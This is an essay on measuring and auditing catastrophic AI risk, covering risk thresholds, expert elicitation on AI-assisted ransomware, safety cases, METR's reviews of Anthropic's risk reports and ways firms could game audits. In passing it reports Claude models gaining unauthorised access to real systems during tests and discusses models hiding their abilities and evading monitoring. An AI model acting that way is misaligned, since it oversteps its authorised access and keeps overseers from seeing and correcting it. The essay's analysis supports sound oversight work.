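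RoMA has done well on less extreme problems. Researchers could calculate the true probabilities for small networks of 300 neurons, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. RoMA came within 1% of them in under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. It also estimated that a language model's answer would stay stable 94.44% of the time in a test of random typing errors, and the true figure was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small when the failure rate is about 5%, but more than a million times the limit in the braking example.

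The typing errors also showed that language models' scores often don't follow a bell curve, even after rescaling. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is then lost, even if the estimate turns out to be accurate. They suggest narrowing the domain, for example to synonym substitutions, where the scores usually do fit. But a certificate for synonyms doesn't cover the typing errors that users will make. Checking every possible variation would avoid the need to assume a bell curve, but the computation needed grows exponentially.

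The certificate does not cover attackers or inputs from outside the agreed domain. Levy and Perl propose that a braking system monitor its surroundings and switch to a safe manoeuvre when conditions such as the weather go beyond what the certificate covers. A general-purpose model has no such clear boundary. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what it can do depends on its prompts, connected tools and surrounding systems, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their models. Levy and Perl leave the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

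### From a scenario to a probability

For harm to a whole society, analysts have borrowed probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear engineering. They divide a possible accident into a chain of events, estimate how likely each event is and combine the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues trace the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 American study of reactor safety.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes a version of probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors start with a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and look for ways each could contribute to harm. They trace the events that would follow, up to the effects on society, and also work backwards from the harm. They then assign each path a likelihood and a severity, and record their evidence and assumptions.

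Assessors give likelihoods as broad bands, often covering a factor of ten, because there is little or no accident history from which to calculate anything more precise. Nuclear analysts can combine the known failure rates of separate parts, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts like that, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. Bands avoid false precision, but they can be too wide to show whether a system meets the threshold. If a regulator allows a 1 in 200 chance of unacceptable harm and the assessors choose the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the true probability could be above or below the limit.

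Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model estimates annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attempt.

In one of the nine scenarios, gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a flaw in software connected to the internet, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom of around $100,000. Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without AI. They assumed that about 700 groups rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations and that 200 of these groups have about ten members. They also assumed that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, 40% of those both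 steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten gangs.

There are probably about 10 gangs, each making about 200 attempts a year, for a total of 2,000. But there could plausibly be 1 to 40 gangs making 75 to 500 attempts each, so the total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000. This range does not yet account for how many attempts succeed.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, such as getting in, moving through the network and encrypting the files. In an invented example, an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success once the previous steps have succeeded, and a successful attack costs the victim $500,000. The chance of completing all five is 3.1%, so 2,000 attempts would lead to about 63 successes and $31 million of damage. If AI raised each chance to 60%, an assessor who looked at any one step would see only a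 modest improvement, but the expected damage would rise to about $78 million.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the wrong answer if the analyst treats linked steps as independent. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating the link between every pair of factors soon becomes impractical, since ten factors form 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues reduced the problem by asking experts to estimate the probability of each step given the AI model's capability and success at the previous step.

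To combine the uncertainties, a computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a distribution of expected annual damage, which is easy to confuse with the distribution of actual damage. System B from the first example had an expected damage of exactly $10 million, below the $50 million limit, but its actual damage had a 1% chance of exceeding that limit. To estimate P(*H* ≤ *T*), the computer would also have to simulate which attacks succeed each year and how much damage each one causes.

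The estimate would also need to include the attacks that matter. Murray and colleagues left out completely new kinds of attack and didn't model how defenders would respond to AI. Jackson and colleagues say that setting a threshold requires an upper bound on risk, but that many current methods may effectively give only a lower bound because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios.

### How widely the experts differed

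No experiment shows how much an AI model with given test results changes the success rate of real criminals, so risk models rely on experts to estimate the change. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a pilot with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of creating and deploying working malware without AI, then asked what the chance would be if the group had a language model that could solve a particular puzzle but nothing harder.

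The experts worked in two groups. They made individual estimates, discussed them and then revised them. The results include estimates from seven experts, two of whom answered only for the two easiest puzzles. The table gives the range of revised estimates in each group.

| Puzzle | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
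| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Group A thought that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that creating real malware is messier than solving an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals would know how to use the model well. Testing models on more puzzles wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it was about what the puzzles measure. Murray and colleagues recommend experiments that compare people's success with and without AI.

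Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but not across groups. For the fourth puzzle, one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55% after hearing colleagues' estimates of 55% and 60%. If everyone had been in one group, the final estimates might have looked much more certain without any more evidence.

A disagreement like this can decide whether a system passes. If Group B's figure for the malware step leads to a 4% chance of unacceptable harm in a full risk model, Group A's figure, which is almost twice as high, would raise that chance to nearly 8%. With a required probability of 95% that harm stays within the acceptable limit, the system would pass if the regulator consulted Group B and fail if it consulted Group A.

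The larger ransomware study used a similar procedure, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes in detail. Nine of the 43 invited experts gave their best guess for each factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

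Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation was 0.38 on average but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were confident despite being far from the average.

Because human panels are slow and expensive, Murray and colleagues asked a language model to play five different security experts, and relied on it for the AI estimates in the other eight scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, which had both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also studies simulated expert panels, cites earlier work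 in which a model's ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

Jackson and colleagues also see a danger of circularity because the models that estimate the risk have much the same design as the models being assessed. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

Nobody can check these estimates against the catastrophes they describe, because those haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest varying the inputs to see which ones matter, and building several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the annual damage even though the same safeguard reduces it most in both. Such results are enough to rank safeguards, but not to decide whether a system meets a risk threshold.

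### What each rule demands of the evidence

With a known limit, the acceptability rule needs only the chance that harm exceeds *T*. Expected harm needs the chance of exceeding every possible amount, because

E[*H*] = ∫ P(*H* > *h*) d*h*,

where the integral runs over all amounts *h* from zero upwards. On a graph of the chance of exceeding each amount, the acceptability rule uses the height of the curve at one point, and expected harm is the whole area under it.

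A regulator can therefore ask for a simpler model. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities for how each depends on the others, to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set threshold. Such a model doesn't have to estimate how far the harm could exceed that threshold.

The ransomware study suggests why estimating the probability of exceeding a limit would help. In the human experts' distribution of total risk with AI, the average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values, so a few extreme values had a large effect on it. Extreme values also distorted the result for the state espionage scenario. The expected damage there fell when attackers used AI, partly because the language model's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates without AI, which removed extreme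 values and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues think that rare, catastrophic outcomes probably account for much of the expected harm, that experts find these hard to judge, and that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given amount.

The limit affects how much easier this probability is to estimate. Suppose annual harm is always at least $1 million, and the chance that it exceeds *h* million dollars is *h*⁻ᵃ. This is a common formula for heavy-tailed harms, whose rare extremes are far larger than the typical case. The smaller the exponent *a*, the more slowly the chance falls as *h* grows. Suppose also that analysts can't tell whether *a* is 1.01, 1.1 or 1.3. The last column of the table shows how many independent years of data they would need to estimate each quantity with a standard error of 10% if *a* is 1.1.

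| Quantity | *a* = 1.01 | *a* = 1.1 | *a* = 1.3 | Highest ÷ lowest | Years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | $18 million | $9.4 million | $4.3 million | 4 | 40 million |
| Chance of exceeding $50 million | 1.9% | 1.4% | 0.62% | 3 | 7,300 |
| Chance of exceeding $1 billion | 0.093% | 0.050% | 0.013% | 7 | 200,000 |
| Chance of exceeding $100 billion | 0.0009% | 0.0003% | 0.00003% | 28 | 32 million |

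(The averages count any harm above $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, as $100 trillion. Without that cap, the highest average would be $101 million, 23 times the lowest.)

If the limit is $50 million, applying the acceptability rule takes about one five-thousandth as much data as estimating expected harm. The error in the estimated probability depends on how many times harm has exceeded the limit, and about 100 such cases are enough for a standard error of 10%. An estimate of expected harm converges much more slowly because it depends on whether the data include one of the few enormous disasters.

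### When crossing the limit is itself rare

The acceptability rule's data advantage shrinks as the limit rises. With a limit of $1 billion, applying the rule takes 1/200 as much data as estimating expected harm, but with a limit of $100 billion it takes almost as much. If society crosses a limit once in 2,000 years, a regulator who waited for 100 crossings would need 200,000 years of data. Even using the zero-failure formula to show with 95% confidence that the annual chance is below 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 years without a crossing.

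In practice, analysts would have to assume a value for *a* and extrapolate, so the range of answers matters more than the speed of convergence. The three exponents give averages that differ by a factor of 4, but chances of exceeding $1 billion that differ by a factor of 7, and chances of exceeding $100 billion that differ by a factor of 28. For a distant limit, the probability can therefore be even more uncertain, in relative terms, than expected harm. (If harm had no cap, the average would be more uncertain than the chance of exceeding $1 billion, though still slightly less so than the chance of exceeding $100 billion.)

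The acceptability rule may still be easier to apply, because the regulator needs to know only whether the probability reaches the pass mark. With a limit of $1 billion, the probability of acceptability is 99.91%, 99.95% or 99.99%, depending on the exponent, so the system meets a pass mark of 99% in every case. But that pass mark allows up to a 1% chance each year of harm above $1 billion, more than ten times the highest estimate of 0.09%. With a pass mark of 99.97%, the system passes only if the exponent is 1.3, so the result again depends on an assumption that the regulator can't check.

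An uncertain limit also reduces the advantage. If the regulator considers every limit from 0 to *M* equally likely, and the limit is independent of the harm, the rule again amounts to minimising expected harm, with anything above *M* counted as *M*. If *M* is $100 trillion, the regulator needs the same estimate as in the first row of the table. If the limit must lie between $40 million and $60 million, the regulator needs only the chances of exceeding amounts in that range, which take about as much data to estimate as the chance of exceeding a known limit of $50 million.

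## What an auditor could check and how firms could game the test

An auditor can check whether a firm followed the published rule, whether its inputs are well founded, and whether later events fit its estimates. A firm can do well on one of these checks and badly on another, for example by doing the arithmetic correctly but greatly underestimating the number of attackers.

### Three checks

The rule is the easiest part to check. Suppose a regulator requires a 95% chance that a system causes no more than 200 deaths a year. The auditor reruns the calculation from the firm's file, confirms that the firm used 200 as the limit, and compares the result with 95%. Dated records should show that the firm didn't redefine harm after seeing a bad result. A cap on expected harm is about as easy to check. If the limit *T* is uncertain, the auditor also has to confirm that the firm used the regulator's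 distribution of *T* and not its own.

The two rules differ more in the inputs an auditor must check. If the limit is known, an auditor applying the probability rule can ignore how far a disaster would exceed it, whereas expected harm may depend mostly on the size of that excess. If the limit is uncertain, the auditor can check whom the regulator asked about it and how the regulator combined their answers, but not whether those answers were right.

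If the limit is known, an auditor can check each year whether harm stayed within it. A forecast of average harm is harder to check. A firm that expected 50 deaths and recorded none may have been right, because a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths averages 50 but usually produces none. If the limit is uncertain, the auditor may never learn what it was, and can test only the forecast of harm.

The firm could instead state its chances of exceeding several fixed numbers of deaths, such as 10, 100 and 1,000. The auditor would compare each forecast with the year's total. The regulator would apply its own distribution of the acceptable limit, *T*, to the forecasts, so the firm would have no influence over the value judgement.

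### What auditors could see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditors would also compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation. At the top level, they could rule out any deception by the company that would change their findings. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, and think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

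An assurance level differs from the confidence level, γ. Suppose a firm gives its auditor 30,000 test results with no failures, enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The 95% figure holds only if the results are complete. An auditor with little access couldn't tell whether the firm had left out a batch with failures, so γ could be 95% while the assurance was weak.

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors would see model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and would interview staff. To check P(*H* ≤ *T*), they would also need every test the firm ran, including abandoned ones, and each expert's separate estimate. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically if any of them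 stops being true. A certificate that harm has a 96% probability of staying within the limit might therefore lapse once the model gained access to a new tool.

A regulator can publish the rule and still protect audit criteria against gaming by disclosing *T*, α and γ but keeping the test questions secret.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would benefit from more demand for audits. The paper does propose safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose financial relationships and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

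### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders have already reviewed one company's claims about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

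The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that nothing prevents. The company splits this risk into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. But it states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. For example, it calls severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

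In October, three METR researchers examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

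This review checked only inputs, and only from documents. The reviewers could say whether the evidence supported the word "low", but they had no numerical limit to test it against. METR had seen more on other occasions. Its review of the previous risk report, from February 2026, also drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

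In November METR published a much deeper investigation, this time into how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Its companion, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain how to combine it.

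Greater access therefore helped METR more than it helped its readers, who have to trust its judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra, who worked on another METR investigation, also thinks that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that producing better evidence matters more at this stage than verification.

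Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on important points, so its reviews are more than a formality.

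Access and independence don't ensure that anyone has thought of the right dangers. Anthropic's case covers eight pathways to catastrophe, and Mowshowitz objects that a company's success against dangers it has planned for is little evidence of how it would handle others. An auditor could check for gaps by writing scenarios the company hasn't seen and counting how many its risk model covers.

### What a stated probability would have changed

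Without a number, readers can't tell exactly what Anthropic and METR agreed on. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated to mean a 75% chance of mitigation. The chance of unmitigated misalignment is then 1% × 25% = 0.25%. A reader who takes the same words to mean 5% and 55% gets 5% × 45% = 2.25%. If every unmitigated case breached the tolerable limit, the system would meet a 99% pass mark on the first reading and fail it on the second.

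The change from "very low" to "low" is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that the risk rose from 0.1% to 1%, or from 0.9% to 1.1%. And if Anthropic meant 0.1% and METR meant 2%, their estimates differed by a factor of 20 even though they appeared to agree.

With a stated probability, METR would have had to say whether it thought 0.25% was too low, and everyone could have compared the figure with later estimates. But the evidence would have been no better. METR's doubts about monitoring would apply equally to "0.25%", and some readers might trust the figure too much because it looks measured.

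### Scoring forecasts against events

The standard way to assess a probability forecast is to penalise its distance from what happened. With the Brier score, a forecaster who gives an event probability *p* gets a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. If the true probability is *q*, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and the other term is zero only when *p* = *q*, so an honest forecast has the lowest average penalty.

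Checking a firm's stated probabilities against its records works well for common events. Suppose a firm says each month that its chatbot has a 5% chance of giving more harmful answers than the limit allows, and the true chance is 20%. The error adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the firm's average monthly penalty, and an auditor could probably detect it from a few years of records.

For rare events, the same score is almost useless. If a firm puts the annual chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the true chance is 1 in 1,000, its error adds less than one millionth to its average penalty. A logarithmic score penalises a forecast *p* by −ln *p* when the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) when it doesn't, which punishes overconfidence about rare events more heavily. But even with this score, an auditor would need, on average, about 2,100 years of operating records before the evidence favoured the true figure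 over the firm's by 20 to 1.

An auditor can't practically confirm a claimed catastrophe risk of 1 in 10,000 per year by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Ten years without one have a probability of 99.9% if the claim is right and 99.0% if the true risk is ten times higher. Under the zero-failure formula, confirming the claim with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, or 300 years for each of 100 independent systems.

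A single catastrophe, by contrast, would cast serious doubt on the claim, but only after people had been harmed. Suppose an auditor assigns a 99% probability to an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 and a 1% probability to an annual risk of 1 in 100. If a catastrophe occurred in the first year, the auditor should then consider the two about equally likely.

Near misses provide earlier evidence. Suppose the firm reached its 1 in 10,000 estimate by expecting two break-ins a year by its AI agents, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. In the first year there are eight. If break-ins are independent and the forecast was right, the chance of eight or more was 0.1%, so the forecast was almost certainly too low. With eight break-ins a year, the estimated risk of catastrophe rises to 1 in 2,500.

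The estimated 1 in 20,000 chance that a break-in leads to catastrophe remains nearly untested. Eight break-ins without a catastrophe show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance is below 31%. An auditor can therefore use near misses to detect that a firm has underestimated how often things start to go wrong, long before there are enough of them to estimate how often the last safeguard fails.

The count also depends on how thoroughly the firm searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned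 about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

If regulators scored firms on near misses, a firm would benefit from searching less. An auditor could counter this by planting fake incidents in the logs. If the firm finds 15 of 20 planted ones, it is detecting about three-quarters, so 12 real incidents suggest a true total of about 16. (The fakes must be as hard to find as the real ones.)

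Auditors can also check, without waiting for a catastrophe, whether a safeguard was working when the firm's estimate assumed it was. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, and that the company downgraded its own February safety verdict in an August report.

### Safety cases and numerical confidence

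When an auditor can't test an estimate against events, they have to judge the argument for it. Engineers set out such arguments in a safety case, which combines claims, reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

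A safety case for an AI system might begin with the claim that there is a 99.9% chance that harm stays within the limit. That claim would rest on narrower ones, that the model can't do certain things, that filters stop most misuse, and that monitoring would catch the rest. Each claim needs evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues criticise one example of an AI safety case for attaching evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks without an argument to connect them.

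The larger complaint from Feakins and colleagues is that AI safety cases usually begin after the developer has built the model. The developer then argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Makers of aircraft engines also test what happens when a bird hits the blades, but they base their safety case on design decisions made throughout development. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence rather than on making safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start.

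Safety engineers disagree about whether to express confidence in the argument as a number. One reason to do so is that doubt about the argument can matter more than the risk it estimates. Suppose an auditor has confidence *c* that the argument is sound, and a sound argument implies a failure probability of *p*. If the argument is unsound, the system might fail for certain. The overall chance of failure is then at most

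*cp* + (1 − *c*).

With *c* at 95% and *p* at 1 in 10,000, this is about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. To guarantee an overall risk below 1 in 1,000, the auditor would need to be 99.91% sure of the argument. (Certain failure is the worst case. If an unsound argument meant a 1% chance of failure, the overall chance would be about 6 in 10,000.)

The objection is that nobody knows how to measure *c*. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and an auditor is 95% sure of each, the auditor can be only 60% sure of the whole argument. If the firm merges the ten claims into five and the auditor is again 95% sure of each, that rises to 77%, though the system hasn't changed. Claims also tend to fail together. For example, a model that can hide its abilities during tests can probably evade monitoring too.

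Describing confidence in words avoids false precision but leaves the same doubts. A number would be easier to justify with a track record. If auditors later found a serious flaw in two of a firm's last 20 safety cases, the firm could hardly claim 99.9% confidence in the next one. Until such records exist, an auditor can best use *c* by calculating how sure everyone would have to be for the system to pass, and then asking whether anyone is that sure.

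### When only the limit pays

Honest estimates are harder to get when a firm's income depends on them. *Effective Utility Functions Induced by Organizational Target-Based Incentives* (Abbas, Matheson and Bordley, 2009) describes how someone who earns a fixed bonus for reaching a target acts as if only reaching it mattered. An AI firm that keeps its licence as long as harm stays within the limit has the same incentive, whatever the regulator cares about.

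Suppose the regulator wants to minimise expected deaths, and no option can cause more than 1,000. The firm chooses the safeguards and wants only to keep its licence.

| Safeguards | Deaths in a year | Expected deaths | Chance of staying within 100 | Chance of staying within 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Any number from 0 to 200, equally likely | 100 | 50% | 90% |
| Erratic | 85% chance of none, 15% chance of 1,000 | 150 | 85% | 85% |

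The regulator prefers the steady safeguards. But if it sets a strict limit of 100 deaths, the firm chooses the erratic ones because they give it a better chance of keeping its licence, even though they lead to 50 more expected deaths.

In *Normative Target-Based Decision Making*, Abbas and Matheson (2005) proposed realigning such choices with a target called the aspiration equivalent. An option's probability of meeting this target equals the option's expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. For the regulator in this example, the utility of *h* deaths is 1 − *h*/1,000, so the steady safeguards have an expected utility of 0.9. They have a 90% chance of staying within 180 deaths, so their aspiration equivalent is 180. With that limit, the firm chooses the steady safeguards too.

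The method requires the regulator to know the distribution of harm for the option it prefers, but it may have left the choice to the firm because it didn't know this. The method can also fail when the firm has a third option. Suppose lax safeguards would cause 170 deaths for certain. With a limit of 180, the firm chooses the lax safeguards because they are certain to pass. With a limit below 170, it chooses the erratic safeguards. No single limit makes the firm strictly prefer the steady safeguards to both alternatives.

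In theory, an uncertain limit would solve this. If the regulator drew the limit at random between 0 and 1,000 after the year ended, the firm's chances of keeping its licence would be 90% with the steady safeguards, 85% with the erratic ones and 83% with the lax ones. These chances equal the expected utilities, so the firm would share the regulator's preferences. A court would probably object to a licence that depends on a lottery. A charge for each death would create the same incentive for a firm that wants to minimise its average costs and can afford to pay.

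Targets can also encourage lying. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) had students make words from sets of seven letters in timed rounds. Some students were told to do their best, some had a goal of nine words per round, and others had the same goal and earned money for reaching it. The students scored their own work, but the researchers could later check the reported scores against the students' written answers. Students who missed a goal were more likely to overstate their scores than those told to do their best, even when no money was involved. They were especially likely to overstate them when they had missed the goal narrowly.

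Students' behaviour in a word game is weak evidence about companies, which have lawyers, auditors and far more at stake. But the finding suggests that auditors should look most closely at estimates just above the pass mark. Suppose 40 systems have estimates within one percentage point of the 95% pass mark, and 30 of them pass. If estimates were equally likely to fall on either side, the probability that 30 or more would pass is about 0.1%. Firms might have inflated their estimates, or they might have improved their systems until they passed. Records of earlier estimates would help auditors tell which happened.

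### Ways to game the probability

A firm can raise its stated P(*H* ≤ *T*) without making anyone safer. These tactics and remedies follow from the rule's definition, and the figures are invented.

| Tactic | How it raises the score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the harm counted | The firm leaves out misuse, or deaths that occur after the year ends | The regulator lists the harms that count and how long to track them |
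| Split releases | Five independent versions each have a 4% chance of breaching the limit, so each passes at 95%, but the chance that at least one breaches it is 18% | One limit and one pass mark cover all of a firm's systems together |
| Choose favourable experts | Five panels estimate the chance of a breach at 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 8%, and the firm submits the 4% | The regulator picks the panel, and the firm discloses every estimate it obtained |
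| Repeat the test | A system exactly at the failure limit passes a 95% test one time in 20, but has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts | Firms register tests in advance and report them all |
| Train for the test | The model learns to behave well on familiar questions | The auditor writes new questions and keeps them secret |
| Push harm into rare disasters | The firm replaces frequent losses just above the limit with a small chance of an enormous one | The regulator adds a second, higher limit or caps expected harm |
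| Look for fewer incidents | Missing records make the failure rate seem lower | The auditor plants fake incidents and measures how many the firm finds |

Narrowing the range of harms counted is the hardest of these tactics to prevent, because every risk assessment has to leave something out. Anthropic's misalignment analysis excludes honest mistakes by its models, which is reasonable if the purpose is to study misalignment. But a regulator that took the result as the total risk would overlook any catastrophe that began with a model's coding error. Auditors could require firms to list their exclusions next to the headline figure, with a rough estimate of the harm from each.

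Some remedies have drawbacks. If one limit covers all of a firm's systems, a large developer may have to withdraw a useful product because another of its products is dangerous. Firms might also split into separate companies to avoid the limit, so the regulator would have to apply it to all systems under common ownership.

Most of these tactics would also lower a firm's estimate of expected harm, which a firm can also lower by understating the size or value of each loss. A firm with a 1% chance of disaster can cut its estimate of expected deaths from 1,000 to 100 by assuming that the disaster would kill 10,000 people instead of 100,000. Under the acceptability rule with a limit of 200 deaths, this assumption would not help the firm, because both death tolls exceed the limit.

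The value placed on a death can affect both a rule based on expected harm and one based on the probability that harm stays within a limit. Suppose an accident would cause $400 million of damage and 20 deaths. If a death counts as $10 million, the total harm is $600 million, but at $2 million it is $440 million. The lower value always reduces expected harm, but it changes the probability of staying within the limit only if it brings the total within it. With a limit of $500 million, a year that included this accident could count as acceptable at the lower value. Under either rule, the regulator should set the value of a death before any firm submits an estimate.
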